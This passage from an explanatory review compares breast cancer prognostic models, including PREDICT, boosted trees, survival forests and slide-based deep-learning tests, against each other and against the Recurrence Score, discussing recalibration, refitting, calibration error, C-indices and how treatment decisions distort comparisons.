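| 486 diagnosed in 2013 | Any | 21 | 27.5 | 62.1 |

PREDICT predicted about three times as many breast cancer deaths as occurred, so a doctor in Sichuan would have been wrong to rely on its percentages. But Zhong and colleagues recalibrated their own model and not PREDICT. They used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from a model's outputs to the observed event rates.

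The published totals allow a rough estimate of how recalibration would have changed PREDICT's predictions. In the first group, PREDICT predicted 80.6 breast cancer deaths and 27 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.335. Multiplying PREDICT's baseline hazard by 0.335 would lower a predicted risk of 12% to 1 − 0.88^0.335, or about 4.2%. When risks are low, the predicted total falls by nearly the same factor. In the second group, whose deaths were not used to calculate the ratio, PREDICT's prediction would therefore fall from 52.6 breast cancer deaths to about 17.6 (52.6 × 0.335). The actual number was 19, and the West China model predicted 25.2. For deaths from any cause, the same method gives 25.9, compared with 21 actual deaths and 27.5 predicted by the West China model.

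On these figures, the new model would have had little or no lead over PREDICT if PREDICT had been recalibrated with one number from local data. PREDICT's prediction of the total number of deaths would then have been slightly closer than the new model's. There were so few deaths that chance could explain that difference, and comparing totals does not test whether the predictions were right at each level of risk. Recalibration would not have changed how PREDICT ranked patients by risk, which it already did about as well as the new model.

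Zhong and colleagues also fitted a Cox model with the same 15 variables as XGBoost. In the full first test group, 94 breast cancer deaths occurred; the Cox model predicted 94.4 and XGBoost predicted 98.4. XGBoost had a significantly better AUROC than the Cox model in only one of the six comparisons, for disease progression in the first test group. This too suggests that the advantage over PREDICT came from the local data rather than boosting.

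The reason PREDICT was so far off is less clear. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences between populations and missing information on how the cancers were found contributed. The 602 women may also have been unusual, since 4.5% of them died of breast cancer within five years, compared with 6.7% of the full test group. The study used the 2017 update of PREDICT, which probably also mattered. Pilgram and colleagues cite a later validation by Chen and colleagues, who applied version 3 to 5,424 Chinese women treated between 2010 and 2020. Predicted five-year survival was within about 2% of observed survival.

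### PREDICT refitted on the new data

Recalibration corrects the average risk but keeps the old coefficients. Researchers can go further and refit the old formula on the new model's training data. Both models are then fitted to the same local patients, so a difference between them comes mainly from the form of the model and how it was fitted. Pilgram and colleagues did this in 2026, in the most informative comparison with PREDICT so far.

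Their training data came from MA.27, a trial of two hormone therapies in postmenopausal women with hormone receptor-positive cancer. It recruited between 2003 and 2008. Of the 7,563 women in the analysis, 187 died of breast cancer within five years, and median follow-up was 4.1 years. Pilgram and colleagues compared five models:

- PREDICT version 3 as published
- PREDICT with its 26 parameters re-estimated on MA.27
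- a random survival forest
- XGBoost
- an ensemble, which takes a weighted average of the refitted PREDICT, the forest and XGBoost

They used 60% of the women for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. Before testing, they refitted the models on the first two parts together. They repeated the procedure with ten different random splits and reported the median results. Each test set contained only about 37 deaths.

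Refitting 26 parameters on about 150 deaths, fewer than six per parameter, is risky by the usual standards. But the refitting started from PREDICT's published values and searched for improvements close to them. The refitted model could therefore keep much of what PREDICT's developers had learned from far larger datasets, while the forest and XGBoost were trained on MA.27 alone.

The team then tested the final models on two other groups. One was 27,064 women from the SEER registries, all diagnosed in 2003 and chosen to resemble the MA.27 patients. The other was 3,825 women from TEAM, an international trial of hormone therapy.

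| Model | MA.27 ICI | MA.27 AUROC | SEER ICI | SEER AUROC | TEAM ICI | TEAM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT as published | 0.042 | 0.738 | 0.039 | 0.765 | 0.034 | 0.701 |
| Refitted PREDICT | 0.005 | 0.799 | 0.010 | 0.825 | 0.079 | 0.707 |
| Random survival forest | 0.003 | 0.744 | 0.020 | 0.753 | 0.073 | 0.648 |
| XGBoost | 0.040 | 0.783 | 0.037 | 0.759 | 0.061 | 0.661 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.746 | 0.018 | 0.792 | 0.073 | 0.678 |

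In MA.27, the forest had an ICI of 0.003, compared with 0.042 for the published PREDICT. Refitting PREDICT removed nearly all of the same error, and the refitted version ranked patients better than the forest. Had the study left it out, readers might have credited machine learning for the improvement. In SEER, the refitted PREDICT had the lowest ICI and the highest AUROC of the five models. XGBoost ranked patients well in MA.27 but was as poorly calibrated as the published PREDICT.

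Calibration also determined the net benefit in MA.27, which Pilgram and colleagues calculated for risk thresholds from 1% to 10%. The refitted PREDICT, the forest and the ensemble had a positive net benefit at every threshold. The published PREDICT had a negative net benefit at thresholds above 7.5%, where using it was worse than treating no one. XGBoost's net benefit curve was unstable. Few women had predicted risks above 8% or 9%, so the curves provide little evidence about thresholds that high.

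### Guessed inputs

The MA.27 trial did not record several inputs that the published PREDICT tool uses, so Pilgram and colleagues filled them in from what they knew about the trial.

| Input | What MA.27 recorded | What the researchers entered |
|---|---|---|
| Year of diagnosis | Nothing | 2003 for every woman |
| Affected nodes | Stage only | 0, 2, 7 or 10, depending on stage |
| HER2 | Only whether she took trastuzumab | Positive if she did, otherwise negative |
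| Smoking | Nothing | Non-smoker |
| Found by screening | Nothing | Halfway between yes and no at ages 50 to 75, otherwise no |
| Type of chemotherapy | Only whether she had it | The stronger type |
| Bisphosphonates | Nothing | None, though about 11% of trial patients took them |

Some of these guesses raise the predicted risk. Version 3.0 lowers the hazard for each later year of diagnosis, so a woman who joined the trial in 2008 but was entered as a 2003 diagnosis got a hazard about 27% too high. When the researchers tried more optimistic and more pessimistic guesses, the published PREDICT's predictions changed substantially. The refitted version's predictions changed less, and those of the forest and XGBoost hardly changed, because these two had trained only on what the trial recorded. A doctor would know most of what the researchers had to guess, so the study probably understates PREDICT's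 accuracy in the clinic.

The guesses do not seem to explain the whole error, however. In the SEER data, the year of diagnosis was known and most node counts were exact, but PREDICT's ICI was almost as high as in MA.27, and its predicted risks were again too high. But Hsiao and colleagues tested version 3.0 on a broader group from the same registries and found that it predicted too few deaths at five years.

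PREDICT may have appeared to overestimate risk in MA.27 because the researchers used its predicted risk of death from any cause but counted only breast cancer deaths as events. Allowing for censoring, roughly 3% of MA.27 women died of breast cancer within five years. With an ICI of 0.042 and most predictions too high, the average prediction must have been around 7%, which is implausible for breast cancer deaths alone because most of these women had small tumours and no affected nodes. The risk of death from any cause would be several points higher for women in their sixties. Using it would also give age too much weight in the ranking, which could explain why refitting raised the AUROC by 0.06. The TEAM results do not fit this explanation neatly, because PREDICT's predictions there were too low. Pilgram and colleagues have published their code, so others can check which risk they used.

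### Women without a PREDICT estimate

PREDICT needs tumour size and grade, among other inputs. In MA.27, size was missing for 20.7% of women and grade for 21.9%, so neither the published nor the refitted PREDICT gave an estimate for 23.8% to 25.8% of women, depending on the test set. The forest and XGBoost can handle missing values, and the ensemble falls back on those two.

The main results for MA.27 therefore compare different groups of women, since both versions of PREDICT were scored on about three-quarters of each test set and the other models on all of it. Pilgram and colleagues also report results for the women whom every model could assess:

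| Model | ICI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT as published | 0.042 | 0.738 |
| Refitted PREDICT | 0.005 | 0.799 |
| Random survival forest | 0.006 | 0.763 |
| XGBoost | 0.043 | 0.802 |
| Ensemble | 0.006 | 0.775 |

On this common subset, the forest loses its small lead in calibration, and XGBoost now matches the refitted PREDICT in ranking. No model beats the refitted PREDICT by more than 0.003 on either measure, which is far less than the variation between random splits.

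For the women with missing data, the forest had an ICI of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.726, whereas PREDICT gives no answer. This advantage matters most to researchers working with old records, as Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge, because a doctor can usually look up a tumour's size and grade. Researchers can also impute the missing values before running PREDICT, as Verheul and colleagues did with the Dutch and Swedish records.

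### Tuning on the ICI

Pilgram and colleagues trained their models to achieve a low five-year ICI, reasoning that patients and doctors act on the predicted percentages. The published PREDICT was not tuned this way, so its higher ICI partly reflects the study's design. In an earlier version of the paper, the team optimised the AUROC instead. This raised the refitted PREDICT's ICI from 0.005 to 0.103, worse than the published tool's, but raised its AUROC only from 0.799 to 0.803. The forest's ICI rose only from 0.003 to 0.008.

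The forest was steadier because the target affected only its settings, such as the number of trees, while its splits still depended on differences in survival. In the refitted PREDICT, the target determined all 26 parameters. Statisticians normally fit such a formula by maximum likelihood, which favors both good ranking and accurate percentages, so a refit of that kind would have been a more conventional comparator.

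A low ICI is also easy to get when deaths are rare. A model that gave every woman the average risk would have an ICI close to 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Pilgram and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its ICI is below 0.03, because differences of 3 to 5 percentage points typically change treatment decisions. That limit is lenient for MA.27, where a model that gave every woman a risk of zero would have an ICI of only about 0.03.

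Because deaths were rare, the team also tried rebalancing, a common machine learning technique that adds artificial cases of the rarer outcome to the training data. The AUROCs changed little, but XGBoost's ICI rose from 0.040 to 0.554, meaning its predictions were off by more than 55 percentage points on average, in a trial where about 3% of the women died.

### Why the gains disappeared in TEAM

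In TEAM, the published PREDICT was the best calibrated of the five models, with an ICI of 0.034 (0.039 in one place in the paper's text). All the models trained or refitted on MA.27 predicted too few deaths, with ICIs between 0.061 and 0.079.

The TEAM patients had more advanced cancers. Only 39.3% had no affected nodes, compared with 71.9% in MA.27, and 11.7% had grade 1 tumours, compared with 32%. Pilgram and colleagues think that MA.27 included too few high-risk women for the models to learn how much affected nodes, large tumours and high grade raise the risk. To test this, they looked at women in SEER with affected nodes and grade 3 tumours of at least 2 cm. The models also overestimated survival in this group and performed about as badly as in TEAM.

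This supports their explanation, but TEAM recruited in several countries, and differences in treatment or in the recording of deaths could also have raised the observed rate. Either way, training on MA.27 data improved predictions for similar patients but made them worse for patients at higher risk. PREDICT probably avoided this problem because its developers had trained it on a much broader mix of women.

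In TEAM, the refitted PREDICT was no longer well calibrated, but it still ranked patients by risk about as well as the published tool. Its AUROC was 0.707, against 0.701 for the published tool, while the forest fell to 0.648 and XGBoost to 0.661. PREDICT's formula fixes the general shape of each effect, such as risk rising smoothly with tumour size, and these shapes seem to have carried over to the new patients better than the splits the trees had learned from 187 deaths.

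A locally trained model can also perform worse than PREDICT on local patients. Pilgram and colleagues describe a study by Basmadjian and colleagues of younger breast cancer patients in Alberta, diagnosed between 2004 and 2020. PREDICT version 2.1, an outdated version built in another country, had an AUROC of 0.78 for five-year survival and 0.73 for ten-year survival. The new model, a random survival forest, scored 0.67 and 0.64 and was less well calibrated.

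### Deep learning and PREDICT

None of these studies compared PREDICT with a deep survival network such as DeepSurv or DeepHit. Zhong and colleagues used boosted trees, Basmadjian and colleagues used a forest of decision trees, and Adjutorium is an automated system that combines several kinds of model. Pilgram and colleagues considered deep learning but decided against it. They had about 7,000 patients, more than 95% of whom had no event, and judged this too little data for a neural network. Most of their inputs were also categories, such as grade, which left few nonlinear relationships for a network to learn.

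The closest evidence is indirect, because Clift and colleagues did not compare their neural network with PREDICT. They trained it on English records that included far more deaths, but it only roughly matched a newly fitted regression. A deep network trained on a large registry might well outperform the published PREDICT on patients from that registry, as simpler models have done. The results from MA.27 and SEER suggest that a refitted PREDICT would be much harder to outperform.

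## Image and gene models tested against genomic tests

PREDICT and the models compared with it mostly used the same few facts from the pathology report. Other models also use a scan of the tumour slide or the activity of dozens of genes. (TumorSight Risk uses breast MRI, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it, according to OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026).) Researchers usually compare these models with the Recurrence Score, which doctors already use to decide on chemotherapy.

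A new model may rank patients better than the Recurrence Score because of its algorithm or because it uses more data. The score leaves out tumour size and grade, so a model that includes them has an advantage even without slide images. Readers therefore need to know how much each input contributes, and how the model compares with a tool such as RSClin, which combines the score with clinical data.

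### How TAILORx assigned treatment

Many of these comparisons use tumours from TAILORx, which enrolled 10,273 women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative, node-negative cancer between 2006 and 2010. The Recurrence Score determined each woman's treatment:

| Recurrence Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Hormone therapy alone |
| 11 to 25 | Hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy, decided at random |
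| 26 to 100 | Hormone therapy and chemotherapy |

The trial's main question concerned the middle group, which included 69% of the women. In that group, hormone therapy alone was non-inferior, meaning that leaving out chemotherapy did not worsen outcomes by more than a preset margin. Sparano, Lama and colleagues (2025) summarise the other results in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models Integrating Image, Clinical, and Molecular Data*. Women with scores of 0 to 10 had few distant recurrences on hormone therapy alone. In an exploratory analysis of the middle group, women under 50 benefited somewhat from chemotherapy, depending on their score and clinical risk.

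TAILORx has stored tumour samples, up to 15 years of follow-up and Recurrence Scores from the commercial laboratory. Studies without the commercial result sometimes recalculate a gene signature from other data. For instance, *Development and validation of a machine learning clinicogenomic model* (Sarafidis, Sifakis and colleagues, 2026) used a research-grade version of an established signature as one of its inputs. Comparing a new model with such a version is risky, because the model could outperform it without outperforming the commercial test.

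### ICM+ and what each input adds

ICM+ is a deep-learning model from the cancer research group ECOG-ACRIN and Caris Life Sciences, a company that sells tumour sequencing. Its inputs are the slide image (I), clinical features (C) and an expanded set of genes (M+). An encoder describes each tile of the slide in 768 numbers, and an attention network condenses all the tiles into one list of 256 numbers. A final network combines this list with the gene data and the woman's age, menopausal status, tumour size and grade. The model outputs a continuous risk score, not a percentage.

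The gene set includes the genes in the Recurrence Score and in several competing commercial tests. Sparano and colleagues call it a 42-gene model, while The ASCO Post's *Can Multimodal AI Models Predict Distant Recurrence Risk* counts another 57 genes whose activity varied widely between tumours.

Only 4,462 of the TAILORx women (43%) had both a usable slide and RNA data. Sparano and colleagues trained and cross-validated their models on 2,808 of them and held out 1,621. They split the women by the research network that enrolled them, which is better than a random split because the two sets come from largely different hospitals. But both sets came from one trial, with the same entry rules and laboratory processing. A stricter design is to train a model in one trial and test it in another. Mamounas, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and Validation of a Multimodal–Multitask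 Deep Learning Approach*, using TAILORx to test a model trained in the NSABP B-42 trial.

In cross-validation, the C-indices for distant recurrence were:

| Model | Over 15 years | Within 5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence Score | 0.617 | 0.738 | 0.518 |
| Recurrence Score with clinical features | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.512 |
| ICM+ | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.656 |

Genes accounted for most of the models' accuracy in predicting early recurrence, within the first five years. The expanded gene set alone had a C-index of 0.757, slightly above the Recurrence Score's 0.738. Adding clinical features to these genes gave the best early result of any model, slightly ahead of ICM+, so adding the slide did not improve early prediction. Neither combined model was significantly better than the Recurrence Score for early recurrence.

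The slide image was the most informative input for predicting recurrence after five years. Its C-index alone was 0.637, close to the full model's 0.656, while the Recurrence Score was barely better than chance. For these late recurrences, ICM+ was significantly better than the Recurrence Score, the clinical features alone, and the clinical features combined with the expanded genes. Over the whole 15 years, it was significantly better than the first two but not the third. Most of the overall gain over the Recurrence Score therefore came from late recurrences.

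Results were similar in the held-out women. Over 15 years, ICM+ had a C-index of 0.733, compared with 0.631 for the Recurrence Score (P = 0.0005). After five years, ICM+ had a C-index of 0.705, compared with 0.527 for the score (P < 0.0001). The model that used clinical features and genes but not the slide also outperformed the score on both outcomes.

These figures come from a congress presentation in December 2025. The paper followed in *npj Breast Cancer* in August 2026, and a news article about it, *AI tool helps predict risk of breast cancer recurrence* (O'Sullivan, 2026), reports different figures. For overall distant recurrence in a test group of the same size, the article gives C-indices of 0.735 for the model, which it calls IICM+, and 0.578 for the Recurrence Score. A revised model could explain the change from 0.733 to 0.735, but not the drop for the Recurrence Score, which is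 a fixed laboratory result. The outcome, the length of follow-up or the formula for the C-index may have changed, or the article may contain an error.

The comparison shows fairly clearly which data helped, but it provides little evidence about how much the algorithm contributed. The reported results do not include a Cox model with a penalty on large coefficients, fitted to the same genes and clinical features. In earlier benchmarks, such models often matched machine learning on gene data. Such a model might also have been just as good at combining the genes with the features a network extracts from the slide.

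The table's model combining the Recurrence Score with clinical features probably used those features poorly, so it cannot stand in for RSClin. Adding them to the score lowered its C-index from 0.617 to 0.600, although size and grade are known to be prognostic. RSClin uses the same kinds of data, and Sparano and colleagues themselves note that in TAILORx it was more prognostic than either the score or the clinical features alone.

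Another reason the Recurrence Score is a weak comparator for late recurrence is that CTS5 is the more natural tool for a woman deciding at year five whether to continue hormone therapy. The study's clinical model includes all of CTS5's inputs except node status, which was the same for every woman in TAILORx. ICM+ outperformed that model on late recurrence, which is better evidence for the slide's value than ICM+'s wide lead over the Recurrence Score.

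### When the score decides the treatment

In TAILORx, women with high Recurrence Scores received chemotherapy because of their scores. If chemotherapy prevented some of their recurrences, the trial data understate how accurately the score predicts recurrence without chemotherapy.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one woman has a score of 20 and a ten-year risk of distant recurrence of 8% on hormone therapy alone, and another has a score of 35 and a risk of 20%. The second woman's hazard is 2.7 times the first's. If both take only hormone therapy, the woman with the higher score relapses first in about 73% of pairs like this in which at least one woman relapses. If the second woman also has chemotherapy and it halves her hazard, her risk falls to about 10.6% and she relapses first in 57% of such pairs. The C-index for these pairs drops from 0.73 to 0.57, although the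 score describes the two tumours just as well as before.

In *Development and validation of an AI-enabled digital breast cancer assay* (2022), a study of an earlier slide-based test, the Recurrence Score alone had a C-index of 0.35 for recurrence within six years. The whole confidence interval (0.26 to 0.48) was below 0.5, so women with higher scores tended to do better. This is plausibly because women with high scores received chemotherapy, though the selection of patients could also have contributed. The C-index was 0.64 for the score with clinical data and 0.76 for the score with the AI test. The AI test's gain is therefore 0.41 over the score alone, but only 0.12 over the score with clinical data.

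Treatment probably explains less of the gap in the ICM+ study. Chemotherapy mainly prevents recurrences in the first few years, so it should have distorted the early results most. Yet the Recurrence Score had a C-index of 0.738 for early recurrence, so its poor result after year five more likely reflects a real weakness in predicting late recurrence.

Because of the same treatment rule, ICM+ was trained on women with high scores who had received chemotherapy. A low predicted risk for such a woman is therefore her risk *with* chemotherapy, and does not show that she could safely go without it.

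A high ICM+ result may not mean that a woman with a low score would benefit from chemotherapy. Among women with scores of 11 to 25, distant recurrence differed by about 13 percentage points between the high-risk and low-risk ICM+ groups, according to Targeted Oncology (2025). The difference was 56 points at scores of 26 or more, but was not clinically relevant at scores of 0 to 10. O'Sullivan reports that the developers suggest ICM+ could identify women with scores up to 25 who might reconsider chemotherapy. But much of the model's advantage is in predicting late recurrence, which chemotherapy may do little to prevent. Because TAILORx randomly assigned women in the middle score group to receive chemotherapy or not, researchers can use its data to test whether chemotherapy lowered recurrence more among those with high ICM+ results than among those with low ones.

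### AI-PathClinRS and RSClin

AI-PathClinRS combines a slide-based score, AI-Path, with clinical data and the Recurrence Score. It was compared with RSClin, a stronger comparator that uses clinical data and the Recurrence Score but not the slide, so the difference in performance should mostly reflect what the slide adds.

ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven multimodal strategy improves risk stratification in early breast cancer* reports results from a 2026 congress. In TAILORx, AI-Path alone had a C-index of 0.678, against 0.640 for the Recurrence Score. The gain again came mainly after year five, when the C-indices were 0.650 and 0.568. AI-PathClinRS had C-indices from 0.710 to 0.794 across patient groups and was significantly better than RSClin. RSClin's developers had used TAILORx data, so RSClin did not have the disadvantage that a tool such as PREDICT has in a new country.

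Together with the ICM+ results, these findings are good evidence that tumour slides contain information about late recurrence that the 21-gene test lacks. Two teams found the same pattern, but both used data from the same trial, so their findings do not independently confirm each other. The model also classified about twice as many patients as high-risk than the entry criteria of NATALEE, a trial of a CDK4/6 inhibitor, did. This is an advantage only if the additional patients are at high risk and the drug helps them.

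The C-indices of AI-PathClinRS and ICM+ cannot be compared directly, even though both come from TAILORx. The Recurrence Score is the same test in every analysis, yet its C-index for overall distant recurrence was 0.617 in the ICM+ training set, 0.631 in the held-out set, 0.640 in the AI-Path study and 0.578 in O'Sullivan. Differences in the women included and the methods used thus changed its C-index by up to 0.06, and could easily explain a difference of 0.03 between two new models in separate papers.

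A fair comparison of RSClin with PREDICT could show how much the gene test adds, because RSClin uses it as an extra input. But RSClin estimates distant recurrence and PREDICT estimates deaths, so a study that counts only one of these events favours the tool designed for it. A gap in calibration might also disappear if researchers adjusted both tools to the local event rate, as the West China example suggested for PREDICT. The tools' rankings of patients by risk are easier to compare than their percentages, provided that both tools are scored on the same women and the same event.

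### The Ataraxis test

The Ataraxis test, named after its developer, uses slides and routine clinical data but no gene measurements. Witowski, Zeng and colleagues trained it on 4,659 patients from ten collections and tested it on 3,502 patients from five others (*Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication*, 2026). None of those five had supplied training data for the survival models, so the evaluation was more independent than the one for ICM+.

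The system's final result, between 0 and 1, is the plain average of a slide score and a clinical score. A group of networks produces the slide score, using an encoder with 303 million weights that was pretrained on 400 million image tiles. A separate group of boosted-tree models produces the clinical score from eight variables: age, tumour stage, nodal stage, three receptors, and whether the cancer is ductal or lobular.

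Three of the test collections included only women who had already had a Recurrence Score, 858 in total. Of these, 67 had a recurrence. The C-indices, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Hospital | Women | Ataraxis test | Recurrence Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmanos, Detroit | 168 | 0.62 (0.49 to 0.76) | 0.54 (0.41 to 0.68) |
| Basel | 269 | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Chicago | 421 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.77) | 0.71 (0.61 to 0.81) |
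| Pooled | 858 | 0.67 (0.61 to 0.74) | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.73) |

In their 2024 preprint, Witowski and colleagues called the test "more accurate than Oncotype DX". In the abstract of the published paper they wrote "numerically higher", which is fairer. But they describe the results in Detroit and Basel as numerically higher and the result in Chicago as equally good, although the Recurrence Score was ahead there.

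### Overlapping intervals and paired differences

The pooled intervals in the Ataraxis study overlap almost completely. Witowski and colleagues point out that this does not prove the two tests are equally accurate. Each interval describes the uncertainty of one C-index, but comparing the tests requires the uncertainty of the difference between the two C-indices, which must be calculated separately.

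The reason is that both tests ranked the same women. If a sample happens to include several women with harmless-looking tumours who relapse early, both C-indices may fall together, and the difference between them changes less than either one. The variance of the difference is:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In the Basel results, the two C-indices differ by 0.15, and their intervals overlap between 0.60 and 0.68. If the errors in the C-indices were uncorrelated, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.31, which just includes zero. With a correlation of 0.3, it would run from 0.01 to 0.29, and the Ataraxis test would be significantly better despite the overlap.

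Applying the same method roughly to all three hospitals, and weighting each difference by its precision, gives an average difference of about 0.05 in favour of the Ataraxis test. If the errors are unrelated, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14. It would exclude zero only if the errors had a correlation above about 0.7, which is unlikely because the two tests' scores have a correlation of only 0.16. This calculation assumes that the true difference is the same at each hospital, which the Chicago result makes doubtful. The data therefore suggest that the Ataraxis test is not much worse than the Recurrence Score and may be better, but they do not establish that it is.

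An image model that only matches a gene test's accuracy could still be useful. Witowski and colleagues estimate that handling, scanning and analysing a slide takes less than an hour, while gene tests take 10 to 30 days. Medicare pays $706 for the first slide-based tests, compared with about $3,800 for a gene test. American guidelines recommend no gene test for triple-negative cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and excess HER2, but the Ataraxis test had a C-index of 0.71 in 230 women with this type of cancer.

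The choice of outcome in this study favoured the new test. Witowski and colleagues trained it to predict any recurrence, including one in the same breast, and used that same outcome to compare it with the Recurrence Score, which was designed to predict distant recurrence. Across all five test collections, 105 of the 279 recurrences were not distant.

Treatment could distort the comparison as it did in TAILORx, because doctors had ordered the Recurrence Score as part of routine care and presumably acted on it. The paper reports that the new test would move 666 of the 858 women into a different risk category. Of these, 526 had intermediate Recurrence Scores and had to move because the Ataraxis test has no intermediate category. The other 140 are more troubling, because they include 103 women whom the Recurrence Score placed at high risk and the Ataraxis test at low risk. If most of those 103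 had received chemotherapy, their good outcomes would not show that they hadn't needed it.

### What a slide adds to a clinical score

Researchers can ask whether using a new test alongside an old one works better than using the old one alone, rather than which of the two is better. A prostate cancer study illustrates this design well. In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) trained networks on slides from men whose prostates had been removed. The outcome was a renewed rise in PSA, a blood marker that should fall to almost zero after surgery. They compared the networks with CAPRA-S, an established score that combines clinical and pathology findings.

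For each group of test patients, they fitted a Cox model with two inputs, the CAPRA-S score and the slide score. In this model, the slide score's hazard ratio describes how risk changes with the slide score among men who have the *same* CAPRA-S score. A value of 1 would mean that the slide adds nothing. The study compared four image encoders, and these are the results for Prost40M, the one with the best average:

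| Test patients | CAPRA-S alone | Slide alone | Both | Adjusted hazard ratio of slide score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen (100) | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.788 | 1.80 (1.27 to 2.56) |
| United States (723) | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.779 | 1.32 (1.15 to 1.52) |
| Brazil (421) | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.788 | 1.21 (1.05 to 1.39) |
| Cologne (330) | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 1.31 (1.07 to 1.62) |

The first three columns of results are C-indices. In the American, Brazilian and German patients, the slide score ranked men less accurately than CAPRA-S. It still improved the combined model because it contained some information that CAPRA-S lacked, although it would have failed a head-to-head comparison.

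In the Cologne row, the slide score was clearly associated with recurrence after adjustment for CAPRA-S (P = 0.010), but it raised the C-index by only 0.002. A significant hazard ratio is therefore not enough to show that a score usefully improves prediction, because with enough patients even a trivial improvement will be statistically significant. The largest gain, 0.063, came from 100 men at the hospital that had supplied most of the training data. Elsewhere the gains with this encoder were between 0.002 and 0.018.

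The choice of encoder also mattered. In the Brazilian patients, slide scores from the other three encoders were not significantly associated with outcome after adjustment. One of them, H-optimus-0, had a hazard ratio of 0.89, meaning that men with higher predicted risks fared slightly better than others with the same CAPRA-S score. Adding its score still raised the C-index from 0.772 to 0.775, because Grisi and colleagues fitted and tested each combined model on the same patients, which allowed the model to give the score a negative weight. A real user would have to fix the weights in advance, so all the C-indices for the combined models are somewhat optimistic.

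Witowski and colleagues ran a similar analysis for breast cancer. In a model that also included the Recurrence Score, grade, hospital and race, the Ataraxis test had a hazard ratio of 2.95 (1.82 to 4.79) for each 0.2 increase. The Recurrence Score's association was weaker and not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence for the new test than the comparison of C-indices, but the Ataraxis test combines the slide with tumour stage and nodal stage, which the Recurrence Score lacks and the model did not adjust for separately. A more informative analysis used only the slide part of the test. It remained significantly associated with recurrence after adjustment for the Recurrence Score and all the clinical variables, so the slide itself seems to add prognostic information.

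### Late recurrence and longer hormone therapy

If slides mainly help to predict late recurrence, they could improve the decision about whether to continue hormone therapy after five years. Mamounas and colleagues studied this decision with data from the NSABP B-42 trial. Postmenopausal women who had completed five years of hormone therapy without a recurrence took either the hormone therapy letrozole or a placebo for five more years.

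They trained their model, MI Clarity, on 2,271 of the women, using the slide, age, node status and type of surgery. They also trained it to predict each woman's lowest bone density result, which was meant to help it learn more useful features. Doctors would not need that measurement to use the finished model. In cross-validation, the high-risk group had 5.7 times the hazard of the low-risk group, and a ten-year risk of distant recurrence about 8 percentage points higher. Unlike the ICM+ presentation, the paper also reports calibration. Average predicted risk was close to the observed 5.5%, and the calibration slope was near 1.

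Letrozole lowered the ten-year risk of distant recurrence by 4.1 percentage points in the high-risk group and by 0.5 points in the low-risk group. The proportional effect was almost the same in both groups, with hazard ratios of 0.61 and 0.66 (P = 0.82 for the difference). The high-risk women gained more because their risk without letrozole was higher. The model is therefore prognostic, but these results don't show that it identifies the women for whom letrozole works.

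That can still help decide who should continue, but node status alone gave a comparable separation. Women with affected nodes gained 5.9 percentage points from letrozole, and women without affected nodes gained nothing. Node status was one of the model's inputs and is already in every pathology report. Before paying for the slide analysis, a hospital would want to know how much the model improves the decision among women with the same node status.

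### Estimating the Recurrence Score from slides

Some researchers train their models to predict the Recurrence Score itself, so that hospitals that cannot afford the gene test can estimate its result. This is easier than training a model to predict recurrence, because every tested woman has a score, so there is no censoring and no need to wait ten years. Chemotherapy also cannot affect the score, because the laboratory tests the tumour before chemotherapy starts.

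*Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (2026) used slides from 8,284 TAILORx patients, 5,877 for fine-tuning and 2,407 for validation. Training on scores provides more data because each woman contributes a score between 0 and 100, whereas a model of distant recurrence learns mostly from the small minority who relapse. The 2026 model also uses age, menopausal status, tumour size, grade, receptor status, type of surgery and race. According to the journal abstract, the researchers also validated it in six independent groups of patients.

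Orpheus, a similar model based on 6,172 cases from three institutions, identified scores above 25 with an AUROC of 0.89, according to *Multimodal histopathologic models stratify hormone receptor-positive early breast cancer* (2025). In *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images* (2026), another model had AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.817 in two external groups. These figures measure agreement with a laboratory test, so they cannot be compared with AUROCs for recurrence or death, which no test at diagnosis can fully predict.

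An AUROC of 0.84 is too low for the slide to replace the gene test for everyone, but it may be enough to rule out a high score in some women. In the first external group, the model labelled 22% of patients as low-risk and had a sensitivity of 0.97. At those rates, among 1,000 women of whom 170 have a high Recurrence Score (about the share in TAILORx), the model would clear 220, including about five with a high score. Roughly 98% of the cleared women would be classified correctly, compared with 83% of all women if a doctor assumed that everyone had a low score. The other 780 women would still need the gene test.

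Women the model labelled high-risk also had more recurrences or deaths than those it labelled low-risk, with hazard ratios of 4.1 and 2.0 in the two external datasets that recorded outcomes. But training a model only to copy the Recurrence Score does not teach it slide features that are unrelated to the score, even if they predict recurrence. A model that matched the score perfectly would also predict as poorly as the score does after year five, when the score's C-index in the held-out TAILORx women was 0.527.

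## How the choice of score and outcome changes the result

The Recurrence Score performed worse than ICM+ by a much wider margin on late recurrences than on early ones, even though the women and the two tests were the same. The score a study reports and the event it counts can matter just as much. Some of these effects are simple arithmetic and can be shown with a few invented patients, while others need a proof or a simulation.

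### Right order, wrong percentages

Suppose 600 women have a true ten-year risk of recurrence of 4%, 300 have a risk of 8%, and 100 have a risk of 20%. Their doctors offer chemotherapy when the predicted risk is 10% or more. Three models predict recurrence for these 1,000 women. An accurate model gives each woman her true risk. A second model doubles every risk. A third, cruder model picks out the 100 high-risk women but gives the other 900 their average risk of 5.3%.

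| Model | Predictions | AUROC | Women flagged | Flagged women who relapse | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4%, 8%, 20% | 0.66 | 100 | 20 | 0.011 |
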